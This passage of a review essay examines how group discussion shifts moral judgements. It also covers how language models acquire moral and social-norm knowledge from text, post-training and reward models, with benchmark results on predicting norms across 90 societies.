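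But the shift does not always appear. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two studies, both registered before data collection began. Participants gave separate ratings of how acceptable and how morally required each of the two options was in ten dilemmas. After discussion, groups rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required, which looks like a compromise that every member can accept. The groups also moved towards their majority's view, and members' later private judgements changed, unlike those in Munich.

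Germar's result suggests a different reading of the Munich experiments, where participants rated only the utilitarian decision. If discussion makes people more tolerant of both options, their ratings of that decision will rise even if they have not become more utilitarian.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Standard dilemmas have a similar problem. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A person who approves of diverting it may care a lot about saving lives. But they may also care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer doing something to doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review research that separates these possibilities with the CNI model, named after its three parameters:

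- C, sensitivity to consequences, is the probability that a person supports acting when the benefits exceed the costs and not acting when they do not.
- N, sensitivity to norms, is the probability that a person follows the relevant moral rule, given that consequences have not decided the answer.
- I, the preference for inaction, is the probability that a person chooses not to act, given that neither consequences nor norms have decided the answer.

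To estimate them, researchers give people four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director has a patient, a foreign student, with a contagious virus. In two versions, the only medicine that will stop the virus spreading would kill the student, so a moral norm forbids giving it. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these versions and only causes stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, so a norm calls for action, but moving her may spread the virus. Again, the virus is deadly in one version and merely unpleasant in the other.

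The three parameters determine the probability that someone supports acting. When the norm forbids acting but the benefits are greater than the costs, as in the trolley case, the probability is C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The first term is the probability that the person judges by consequences, which here favour acting. The second is the probability that the person judges by neither consequences nor the norm but favours action anyway. When the norm forbids acting and the benefits are smaller than the costs, the probability is just the second term, (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). When the norm requires action, each probability increases by (1 − C)N.

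The example below uses invented numbers to show why four versions are needed. It starts with people who have C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, and changes one parameter at a time.

| Version of the dilemma | Starting point | C rises to 0.5 | N falls to 0 | I falls to 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits greater | 51% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Norm forbids acting, benefits smaller | 21% | 15% | 35% | 35% |
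| Norm requires acting, benefits greater | 79% | 85% | 65% | 93% |
| Norm requires acting, benefits smaller | 49% | 35% | 35% | 63% |

In the first row, support for acting rises from 51% to 65% whichever parameter changes, so a researcher who used only this kind of dilemma would see the same utilitarian shift in all three cases. The other rows show that people in the first case have become more responsive to outcomes, people in the second have stopped caring about the norm, and people in the third have become more willing to act whatever the situation.

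*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used this kind of modelling to compare individuals with groups. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. This counts against the stress explanation, which implies that people in groups should be less troubled by breaking a norm. It also does not look like the general tolerance that Germar found, because groups that had only become more willing to approve of whatever action they were considering should have shown a weaker preference for inaction.

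The finding about reluctance to act (I) is probably the least secure of the three, because the test measures I less reliably, which makes a difference easier to miss. When researchers tested the same people a month apart, scores for C and N were fairly stable (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but scores for I were much less stable (0.41).

More thinking by itself may not produce the same pattern. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used the same model and found that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to norms. Discussing a dilemma with others seems to draw attention to outcomes instead. But given Germar's results, a utilitarian shift is at best a tendency in some groups and on some questions, so it would be unwise to build it into a prediction as a fixed correction.

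### Deliberative polls

Strangers rarely have to agree on a number in two or three minutes. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what a whole public would think if people had time and good information. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and send them briefing materials that set out the case for and against each proposal. They then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with a trained moderator and question experts who disagree with one another. Participants answer the same survey again at the end. South Korea used a related process in 2017 to help decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori.

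Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree on anything, and they fill in the final survey privately. The poll therefore measures the judgements people hold after discussion, which form a consensus only if people happen to converge and learn that they have.

America in One Room, held near Dallas in September 2019, brought together about 526 registered voters from across the United States to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. These subjects raise moral questions, but most of the survey questions were about policy proposals, not whether acts were right or wrong. A comparison group answered the same surveys without attending.

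*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results, focusing on 26 proposals that had sharply divided Republicans and Democrats beforehand. On most of them, the two parties ended up closer together. The largest shifts were often in the party that had favoured a proposal. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from about 80% to about 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Members of each party also came to feel more than ten points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

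The comparison group makes it unlikely that news events caused these changes. But the voters at the event had balanced information, moderators, access to experts and a weekend with political opponents all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The participants were also people willing to give up a weekend to discuss politics, though organizers can partly check how they differ from people who stayed at home by comparing the two groups' first answers.

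### When discussion makes people more extreme

Older research gave reason to expect the opposite. In many experiments since the 1960s, groups that leaned one way before a discussion leaned further that way after it, which psychologists call group polarization. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) demonstrated this with political questions. About 60 people from the Colorado cities of Boulder, which is liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is conservative, discussed same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and an international treaty on climate change in small groups with others from their own city.

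After the discussions, the liberals had become more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, even in the answers they gave privately. Opinions also became more alike within each group and each city, and the two cities ended up further apart.

Sunstein offers several reasons for this. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members think of favor that side, so they hear new support for it and little against it. People who want the group's approval may take a slightly stronger position than the average member. And people often hold moderate views because they are unsure, so finding that others agree makes them more confident and more extreme.

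Jury decisions are closer to moral judgements. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), had mock juries decide how much a company should pay as punishment for harming someone. Juries tended to award more than their typical member had favoured before the discussion. In about a quarter of them, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had started with. No weighted average of the jurors' initial figures could exceed the highest of them.

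The Colorado groups were politically uniform, had no balanced briefing and discussed each subject only briefly to reach a joint verdict. Voters in America in One Room met political opponents, heard both sides and never had to decide anything together. Any of these differences could have contributed to the opposite results.

The Buenos Aires experiment helps to isolate the effect of a group's make-up, because the rules were the same for everyone and people with different views ended up together more or less at random. Navajas and colleagues found that the group's average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale in 41% of discussions, moved towards it in 43%, and stayed the same in the rest. Moves towards the middle were larger, at about 1.5 points compared with 1.1 for moves away.

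Balanced groups and groups that reached consensus were more likely to become moderate. Consensus had less of a moderating effect in lopsided groups because of the middle member's influence. In a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle member is at 9, so if the group agrees on a rating near 9, it ends up more extreme than its initial average. The same process can therefore make some groups more moderate and others more extreme, depending on their members.

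Navajas and colleagues measured polarization as distance from the middle of a scale, while Fishkin and colleagues measured it as distance between Republicans and Democrats. If everyone in both parties had moved to the same extreme position, polarization would have risen by the first measure and vanished by the second.

### What a model would need to know

Suppose a language model has to predict the outcome when three people discuss whether an act was acceptable, and it is given only the average of their first ratings, which is 5. If the ratings are 0, 5 and 10, the group will probably settle near 5 or fail to agree. If they are 2, 3 and 10, the average is the same, but the middle member's influence will probably pull the answer below 5. The model needs the separate ratings and each person's confidence, because the group is more likely to fail to agree when an unsure middle member sits between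 two confident opponents.

The model also needs information about the kind of conversation. Three people from Boulder will probably hear different arguments than three people picked at random would, even if the two groups' ratings match. A group asked for a joint answer can give one that no member holds an hour later, as in Munich, so the model must be told whether to predict the group's answer or its members' private views afterwards. The medium may also matter. Keshmirian found that groups meeting in person reached more varied verdicts than groups on Zoom, although private ratings varied about equally in the two experiments.

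Arguments are the hardest part of a discussion to predict. Before the five friends discussed the private message, most of them leaned towards leniency, and their median rating for the wrongness of reading it out was only 3 out of 10. Mediation would predict a group rating of about 3, and group polarization would predict a lower one. They settled on 7 because one of them mentioned that the sender had asked for secrecy. A model given this information might have predicted the change, but it could not have done so from the ratings alone, however many similar groups it had been trained on.

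## What text records of moral agreement, and what training makes of it

If one of the five friends posts online only that they all agreed it was pretty bad to read the message out, the post leaves out their reason, which was that the sender had asked for secrecy. A model trained on the post could learn to condemn reading out any private message, even when the sender wouldn't mind. If the friend had written down the whole argument, the model could also have learned when the verdict applies.

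### What people write down and what they leave out

People write a great deal about right and wrong. Advice columns, court judgments, sermons and novels give verdicts and often the reasons for them. Some internet forums contain whole arguments. On Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel they were in and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The strangers give verdicts, argue with one another and sometimes change their minds, all in writing.

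Much of what people do to maintain norms is never written down. For example, a man takes a phone call during a family dinner, his grandmother enforces a norm by looking at the phone, and he puts it away.

Other norms are too obvious to mention. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) call this kind of gap "reporting bias". People don't write down what they assume everyone sees and hears. The paper is mainly concerned with physical facts, but the point also applies to morality. Hardly anyone writes that they stayed at a friend's house and did not read the friend's diary. Stories about someone who did read it usually include the outrage, so a model can still learn that people disapprove, but it may not learn how rarely people do it. In Bicchieri's terms, text is probably a better guide to normative expectations than to empirical ones.

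These gaps are smaller than they first appear, because novelists describe raised eyebrows and awkward silences, and children's books spell out rules that adults take for granted. The absence of people who write little or nothing is harder to make up for. Writers may also hide in print the opinions they hide in conversation, in which case the text reproduces pluralistic ignorance.

A written description also leaves out most of the situation. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in text. So even a perfect record of how people judge written descriptions could be a poor guide to how they judge the same events in person.

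### Why training reproduces the mix

Talat and colleagues describe how a model learns from pairs that each consist of a situation *s* and a judgement *j* that someone wrote about it. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(*j* | *s*)

Here p(*j* | *s*) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded judgement, and the sum runs over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is close to zero if this probability is close to one, and very large if it is close to zero. Pre-training applies the same penalty to every next token, so much the same reasoning holds for verdicts scattered through ordinary prose.

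Suppose 56% of the recorded judgements of some act are that it is acceptable and 44% that it is wrong. If the model gives "acceptable" the probability p, its average penalty is −0.56 log p − 0.44 log(1 − p). The penalty is smallest when 0.56/p = 0.44/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.56. The best-fitting model therefore matches the proportions in the text instead of always picking the majority view.

Those proportions can combine very different groups of writers. Let *k* stand for one group in one period, w(*k*) for its share of the text about the situation, and p(*j* | *s*, *k*) for the share of its judgements that are *j*. The best-fitting model then gives

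p(*j* | *s*) = Σ w(*k*) × p(*j* | *s*, *k*),

where the sum runs over all groups and periods. In an invented example, acceptance of the act rises over three periods, and the later periods supply more of the text:

| Period | Share of the text | Acceptance in that period | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
| Latest | 50% | 70% | 35 points |
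| All text | 100% | | 56% |

People are now at 70%, so the model, at 56%, is 14 points behind them even though it has learned the text perfectly. Training would discourage the right answer. With natural logarithms, a model that always answered 70% would have an average penalty of 0.729 on this text, compared with 0.686 for one that always answered 56%.

The weights are based on the number of pieces of text rather than the number of people. Suppose that in the latest period the 30% who still object write about the act three times as often as the 70% who accept it. For every 70 posts that accept it, 90 object, so acceptance in the latest text is only 44%. If each period's share of the text stays the same, acceptance across all periods falls from 56% to 43%, and the model reflects a majority against an act that most people accept.

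Developers can change the weights deliberately. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* suggests giving more weight in training to the language of groups that have been disadvantaged or whose outlook a society wants to encourage. This raises w(*k*) for those groups, but it cannot supply judgements that nobody wrote down.

A real model only approximates the best fit to its training text. Bisk and colleagues argue that this kind of training discourages models from learning rare cases properly, because common ones outweigh them. A small community's view may therefore have even less influence on the model than its share of the text would give it.

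### Recovering the present from old text

The 56% figure applies when nothing in the question indicates a period, but usually something does. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* describes a corpus as a sample from varieties of language, which differ by who is writing, in what setting and when. Each variety has its own patterns of words and grammar, so a model must learn these differences to predict text well, and it can use them to infer which writers a passage resembles.

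Suppose a question about the act contains a phrase that appears in 5% of texts from the earliest period, 10% from the middle one and 60% from the latest, and that within each period the phrase is unrelated to the writer's verdict. Texts from the earliest period that contain the phrase then make up 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the corpus, those from the middle period 3% and those from the latest 30%. The latest period therefore supplies 30 of every 34 such texts, and acceptance among texts with the phrase is (1 × 30% + 3 × 50% + 30 × 70%) ÷ 34, or about 67%. If the question instead gave a date in the latest period, a model that used the date correctly would answer 70%.

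So a model trained on fixed text can learn the separate components of that text and choose between them instead of averaging everything. Text also contains direct reports of opinion, such as newspaper articles on surveys. A model that has learned these could give the current figure even if most of the moral verdicts in its corpus are old.

The same ability can also make the answer worse. If the phrase were old-fashioned and became less frequent over time (60%, 10% and 5%), the model would answer 39%. Identifying the period also does not correct for some people writing more often than others. If objectors write three times as often, a model that identifies the latest period with certainty will answer 44%, because that is the share in that period's text.

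### From a moral direction to Delphi

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral judgements inside BERT, a language model trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. BERT represents a sentence as a list of hundreds of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers entered questions such as "Should I lie?" and "Should I help?" and calculated the direction along which the points varied most. Acts that people approve of lay towards one end and acts they condemn towards the other, so any new phrase's position along this direction could serve as its moral score.

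They compared the scores with yes-or-no answers to more than a hundred questions from 29 students and 234 online participants. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. BERT's scores also reflected some context, since "killing time" scored mildly positive and "killing people" scored lowest. Nobody had trained BERT to judge anything, so this information must have come from the text it was trained on.

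The match was much looser for individual acts. On a scale from −1 to 1, eating meat scored −0.6, while the online participants put it at 0.8 and the students at 0.0. Having a gun for self-defence scored −0.7, the same as among the students, but the online participants were evenly split. When Schramowski and colleagues calculated the direction from randomly chosen verbs, the scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Finding the moral information in the representations therefore required a well-chosen set of questions.

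Later in 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took a more direct approach. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they trained a model, Delphi, to give moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday acts. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements, and its verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 92.8% of examples outside its training data.

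According to Talat and colleagues, all the datasets behind Delphi took their situations at least partly from Reddit, and three of them relied largely or entirely on the forum Am I the Asshole. But the judgements came from crowd workers, people researchers pay small sums to do short tasks online. Delphi therefore learned what these workers thought of short descriptions of the situations, not the verdicts the forum's users had reached by arguing. This makes its training data closer to separate judgements than to discussed ones.

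Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they produced some of the 1.7 million entries by rule, so there are fewer separate human verdicts than entries. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with the second version. They describe the crowd workers as mainly educated, white and American. Delphi correctly classed kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, which many people there find offensive.

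Some of the judgements are not moral. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included social conventions because they accept research that finds no clear line between conventions and moral norms. That is defensible, but it means Delphi's overall accuracy does not show how well it predicts moral judgements in the narrower sense.

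Much of Delphi's ability probably came from its earlier training on text. Trained on only 0.1% of the examples in the Norm Bank, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with about 93% with all of them. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 60.2% on the same kind of test, but 82.8% after the researchers put some worked examples in the question. The examples probably showed GPT-3 which kind of answer the researchers wanted, since so few could hardly have taught it much about morality.

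Small changes in wording can also switch a model between describing the world and describing an ideal. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and it disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the share fell to 0.2%. This makes sense for a model trained on text, because people write about both the rights others have in practice and the rights others should have.

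### How post-training shifts the mix

Developers rarely release a model that simply reproduces the proportions in its corpus. During post-training they reward some answers over others, and the separate model that often supplies the reward is called a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that this training approximates:

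new probability of an answer = (old probability × exp(β × reward)) ÷ Z

The number β determines how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. What matters when comparing two answers is the difference in their rewards. In the invented example, the odds of "acceptable" against "wrong" are 56 to 44. The table shows what happens to three different starting points when the reward favours "acceptable":

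| β × difference in reward | Starting at 56% | Starting at 44% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% | 1% |
| 1 | 78% | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 60% |

A moderate reward can thus turn a minority view in the text into the model's usual answer. A strong reward makes the model give the same answer nearly every time, even when the population is split almost evenly, so its ordinary replies no longer show the split. But a view very rare in the text needs a much stronger reward before the model will express it often, and a view with a probability of zero would stay at zero.

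The reward also depends on the text. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers, where people have marked which answer they prefer. Christian and colleagues studied ten such models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier research had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

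In 27 versions of the question that asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love", higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", as one would expect if the models differ in what they value. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Gemma models that had only been through pre-training.

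They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical settings and data. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. It took about 100,000 or more preference pairs to largely remove it, and that many did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen. In another team's reward models, a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

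Pre-training can therefore affect the final answer twice, through the old probabilities in the formula and through the reward. But the evidence is narrow, because Christian and colleagues measured how reward models rank single words, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" does not show whether a model would excuse a lie. They also did not trace the difference to particular texts, so their results do not show whether Llama's corpus contained more writing about freedom or something else in Meta's training caused the difference.

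Raters' preferences also affect whose opinions a model reflects. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups and found a poor match for several groups. A developer who wanted a model to reflect a whole society would therefore have to check the raters and the reward model as well as the corpus.

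### Can a model learn social meaning from text alone?

Bisk and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to a complete and balanced corpus of moral judgements. They distinguish five levels of experience from which a machine could learn language: a small curated corpus, the whole internet, sight and sound, physical action, and social life. Learning at the social level requires taking part, because people use words to affect one another, and a learner discovers a word's effect by using it and seeing how others respond. A toddler who says "You're so lame!" learns the force of the insult from the reaction. Bisk and colleagues conclude that this kind of experimentation "is simply not possible with a fixed corpus".

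They also criticize datasets that keep only the labels crowd workers agree on. These labels leave out the status, role and intentions of the people involved, and discarding disputed examples removes the cases where people most need to talk. "Don't be a fool" may be playful to one person and hurtful to another who once struggled at school, and a majority vote among strangers can't settle which it is.

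Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They regard values such as fairness as social objects, which consist of everything people in a society have meant by them, including the contradictions. No individual has direct access to all of this. People can share only what they communicate, and much of that ends up in language. In their view, all text taken together is therefore a good model of a society's shared meanings, and a language model approximates that text. Having no body may even help, since bodily experience ties each person to one point of view.

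On this view, a model that has only been pre-trained already grasps morality "in concept", because it has learned how people use moral ideas and argue about them. Post-training removes some of the moral systems already in the model and keeps the ones the developer prefers, rather than adding values to an amoral machine. If Delphi had approved of helping a friend spread fake news, Pock and colleagues would have asked whether some real group of people thinks that way, instead of treating the answer simply as an error to correct.

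The mixture formula supports part of this argument. A good enough model does learn the components as well as the total, and post-training can hide components without necessarily erasing them. But a model could learn every moral position in a society without learning which ones its members have agreed on. Agreement depends on how many people hold each position and what they believe about one another, and a position's share of the text can be a misleading guide to both. Pock and colleagues concede that models fail to capture cultures with strong oral traditions and small communities that leave little writing. They treat this as a practical shortcoming, but it means that a model can't be used to find out what such a community has agreed on.

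Bisk and colleagues' argument also has a weakness, because text contains many reports of how words affect people. Someone may write that they called their brother a coward and he did not speak to them for a year. A model can learn about the force of the insult from thousands of such stories without insulting anybody. Bisk and colleagues were writing about learning language, and they took the slowing gains of the models of 2020 as a sign that models were running out of things to learn from text. Models have since improved far more than this suggested, though many now also learn from images and from people's reactions to their answers.

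Stories cannot easily replace the chance to try something and see what follows. Suppose people mostly apologize to friends who are likely to forgive them. The text will then contain many apologies followed by forgiveness, and a model that learns from it may overestimate how much an apology achieves with someone who is still furious. A person who apologizes to all kinds of people quickly learns when apologies are less effective. A model can therefore learn from text what usually happens when people behave as they usually do, and still be wrong about what would happen if someone brought a new argument into a dispute.

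## How well models predict the norms people hold now

If models learn from text what people usually do and think, they should at least pass the least demanding of the four tests, predicting the judgements people hold now. Recent models do this very well for American etiquette. They are much worse at identifying how norms differ between societies, and some common scoring methods hide this weakness.

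### 555 everyday scenarios

The strongest evidence that text is enough comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study combined 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. The American participants, who also numbered 555, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

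The researchers then told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to imagine that a number of Americans had rated each scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimals. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants had given ratings that lay further from the average than that. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models:

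| Model | Average miss, in points | Participants further from the average | Same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because participants could only give whole numbers. GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%), but its errors were larger. This can happen because variance explained measures how well the estimates track the ratings, and a model can put the scenarios in the right order while rating them too high or too far apart.

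The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, but three of the four models put it between 2.4 and 4.9. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of hymn books and scripture, while the models treated reading as something a person does alone instead of paying attention. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling at the movies too low. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60. The researchers compared every model with the same survey averages, but the slight imprecision in those averages explains only a little of this correlation. Averaging the answers of several models would therefore correct only some of the errors.

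The models estimated norms well without any direct experience of settings such as a church or a job interview. Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn norms from language alone. That goes a bit too far, since people's ratings had also shaped these models in post-training.

### Why a decent guess beats almost everyone

The comparison with individual participants is less impressive than it sounds, because the models estimated the average rating while each participant gave their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus may rate it 9 and still know that most people would rate it lower.

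The five friends' first ratings were 2, 2, 3, 8 and 9, with a mean of 4.8. The closest rating, 3, is 1.8 points from the mean, so any guess between 3 and 6.6 is closer to it than all five ratings. A stranger could make such a guess by picking the middle of the scale without hearing the story.

The same thing happens in the American data. The paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario and a typical standard error of 0.32 for the average. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so the ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If they follow a bell curve, one person's expected distance from the average is

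2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6 points.

Over 50 scenarios, lucky and unlucky ratings mostly cancel out. If participants differed from one another only by chance, a model could miss by an average of 1.2 points, almost twice as much as GPT-4.5 did, and still beat about 99% of them. Real participants vary more, and about 4% of them did better than Claude Sonnet 4's rounded estimates, which missed by 0.95. But a decent estimate of the average will still beat most individuals, even if they all know the norms as well as the model does.

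The mathematician Olle Häggström sees the comparison the other way round. In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), he writes that the test favours humans, because human answers define what counts as correct. This is true of people as a group, but no participant sets the average alone, and only the models knew that they were supposed to hit it. (Häggström also warns that a model may know a norm without being inclined to follow it, and these tests measure only the knowledge.)

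Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their perception of a shared standard more than a personal preference, so each rating is an estimate of what society thinks. This is convincing for some scenarios. For example, someone who rates belching at a job interview 0 is unlikely to be reporting a personal preference.

Even if every rating were an estimate of the shared standard, the comparison would still favour the model. The average of many estimates is usually closer to the truth than a single one, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Unlike a single participant, a model that has learned from the writing of millions of people benefits from this averaging. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

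A fair test would also ask people to estimate the average, as Strimling and colleagues recommend for future research. This would separate people who disagree with a norm from people who misjudge it. If participants missed the average by about half a point, they would beat all four models, and the result in the table would mostly reflect the different questions people and models were asked. If they typically missed by more than a point, the models would predict American norms better than most Americans do. That is quite possible for some subjects. The men in Riyadh took roughly this test about women working, and most of them underestimated support for it.

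*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) compares 2,046 people with 35 models on 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". People and models both said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most people would. To score high, a respondent had to share the majority's view and predict it correctly. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people. Most of these models are old, the statements concern general common sense, and the score mixes a respondent's own opinion with their prediction. Still, the models did much worse relative to people here than in the American etiquette study.

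None of this affects the finding that GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance, because that finding doesn't compare the model with individuals. A model can predict fairly precisely what everyday behaviour people in the United States find appropriate.

### Ninety societies

A norm that holds in the United States may not hold in Algeria or Japan. The benchmark for testing whether models predict such differences comes from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, made up of 15 behaviours in 10 situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) compared the survey with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini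 3.1 Pro. It asked each model for the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

Within a single society, the models again did well. The average correlation between their estimates and the survey was between 0.83 and 0.87. But a model can get a correlation like this without knowing anything about how societies differ. In the following invented example, a model gives the same answers for two societies:

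| Scenario | Society A | Society B | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Eating in a park | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Kissing in a park | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Shouting in a library | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

The model's estimates correlate at about 0.97 with the ratings in each society because both societies approve of laughing at parties and disapprove of shouting in libraries. But the estimates don't show that kissing in a park is acceptable in society A and unacceptable in society B, which is the difference a visitor would need to know.

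Eriksson and colleagues therefore took each scenario separately and first compared how widely the models' estimates and the survey averages varied across societies. For the four models, the spread of the estimates was on average between 43% and 49% of the survey's spread. Some of the survey's spread is sampling noise, and removing it raises these figures to between 47% and 54%.

They then tested how well the models predicted which societies were stricter about a given scenario. The average correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or from 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers. A model that predicted every society's true average would have reached about 0.90, so the survey's imprecision is not the main reason the correlations are low.

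The two failures are connected in practice, although a model could rank the societies perfectly and still place them too close together. A forecaster who knows little about how societies differ should keep the estimates close together, because large differences guessed in the wrong direction produce large errors. If the estimates correlate with the true values at 0.3, squared error is smallest when the estimates spread 30% as widely as the true values. Judging by the averages, the models' estimates spread somewhat more than that. Widening the spread to match the real differences would therefore make the estimates less accurate, unless the models also learned which societies differ.

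When a model is given a society's name, its answers stay too close to a common profile, although the mixture formula implies that it should answer from that society's part of the text. To see what the models assume by default, the researchers also left out the society's name. Three of the four models then gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default answers, the United States placed between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

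Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individuals. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the survey averages than 46% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82% did, with the other two models in between. Depending on the society, the models beat anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the respondents. A decent estimate wins this comparison easily, so beating only about half of the respondents is a poor result. The models' average errors were 14% to 19% of the length of the scale, compared with 8% to 10% in the American study. The errors were larger partly because all four models overestimated how strict people were, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on average.

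### Why kissing is easier to predict than talking

The models' estimates matched the survey better for some behaviours than for others. The average correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the survey across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting, 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

The survey also asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. Models did better on scenarios for which more people answered that the behaviour was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or lacking sense. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the size of the differences between societies, so it was not just because societies differ more about such behaviours. The researchers first noticed the pattern in GPT-5, publicly registered a prediction that it would appear in the other three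 models, and then found it in all three.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss differences over vulgar behaviour more openly in writing, so training data contains more of them. This fits the reporting bias that Bisk and colleagues describe. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but hardly any explain how acceptable it is to chat in a waiting room, even if that varies between countries.

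The suggestion is a guess, because nobody counted how often the training text discusses each behaviour. With only 15 behaviours, kissing and flirting may also share some other feature. The researchers note that vulgarity is related to moral concerns about purity, and models may be better at predicting those concerns in general. They also could not tell whether the models lack knowledge about most societies or have it but fail to turn it into the right numbers.

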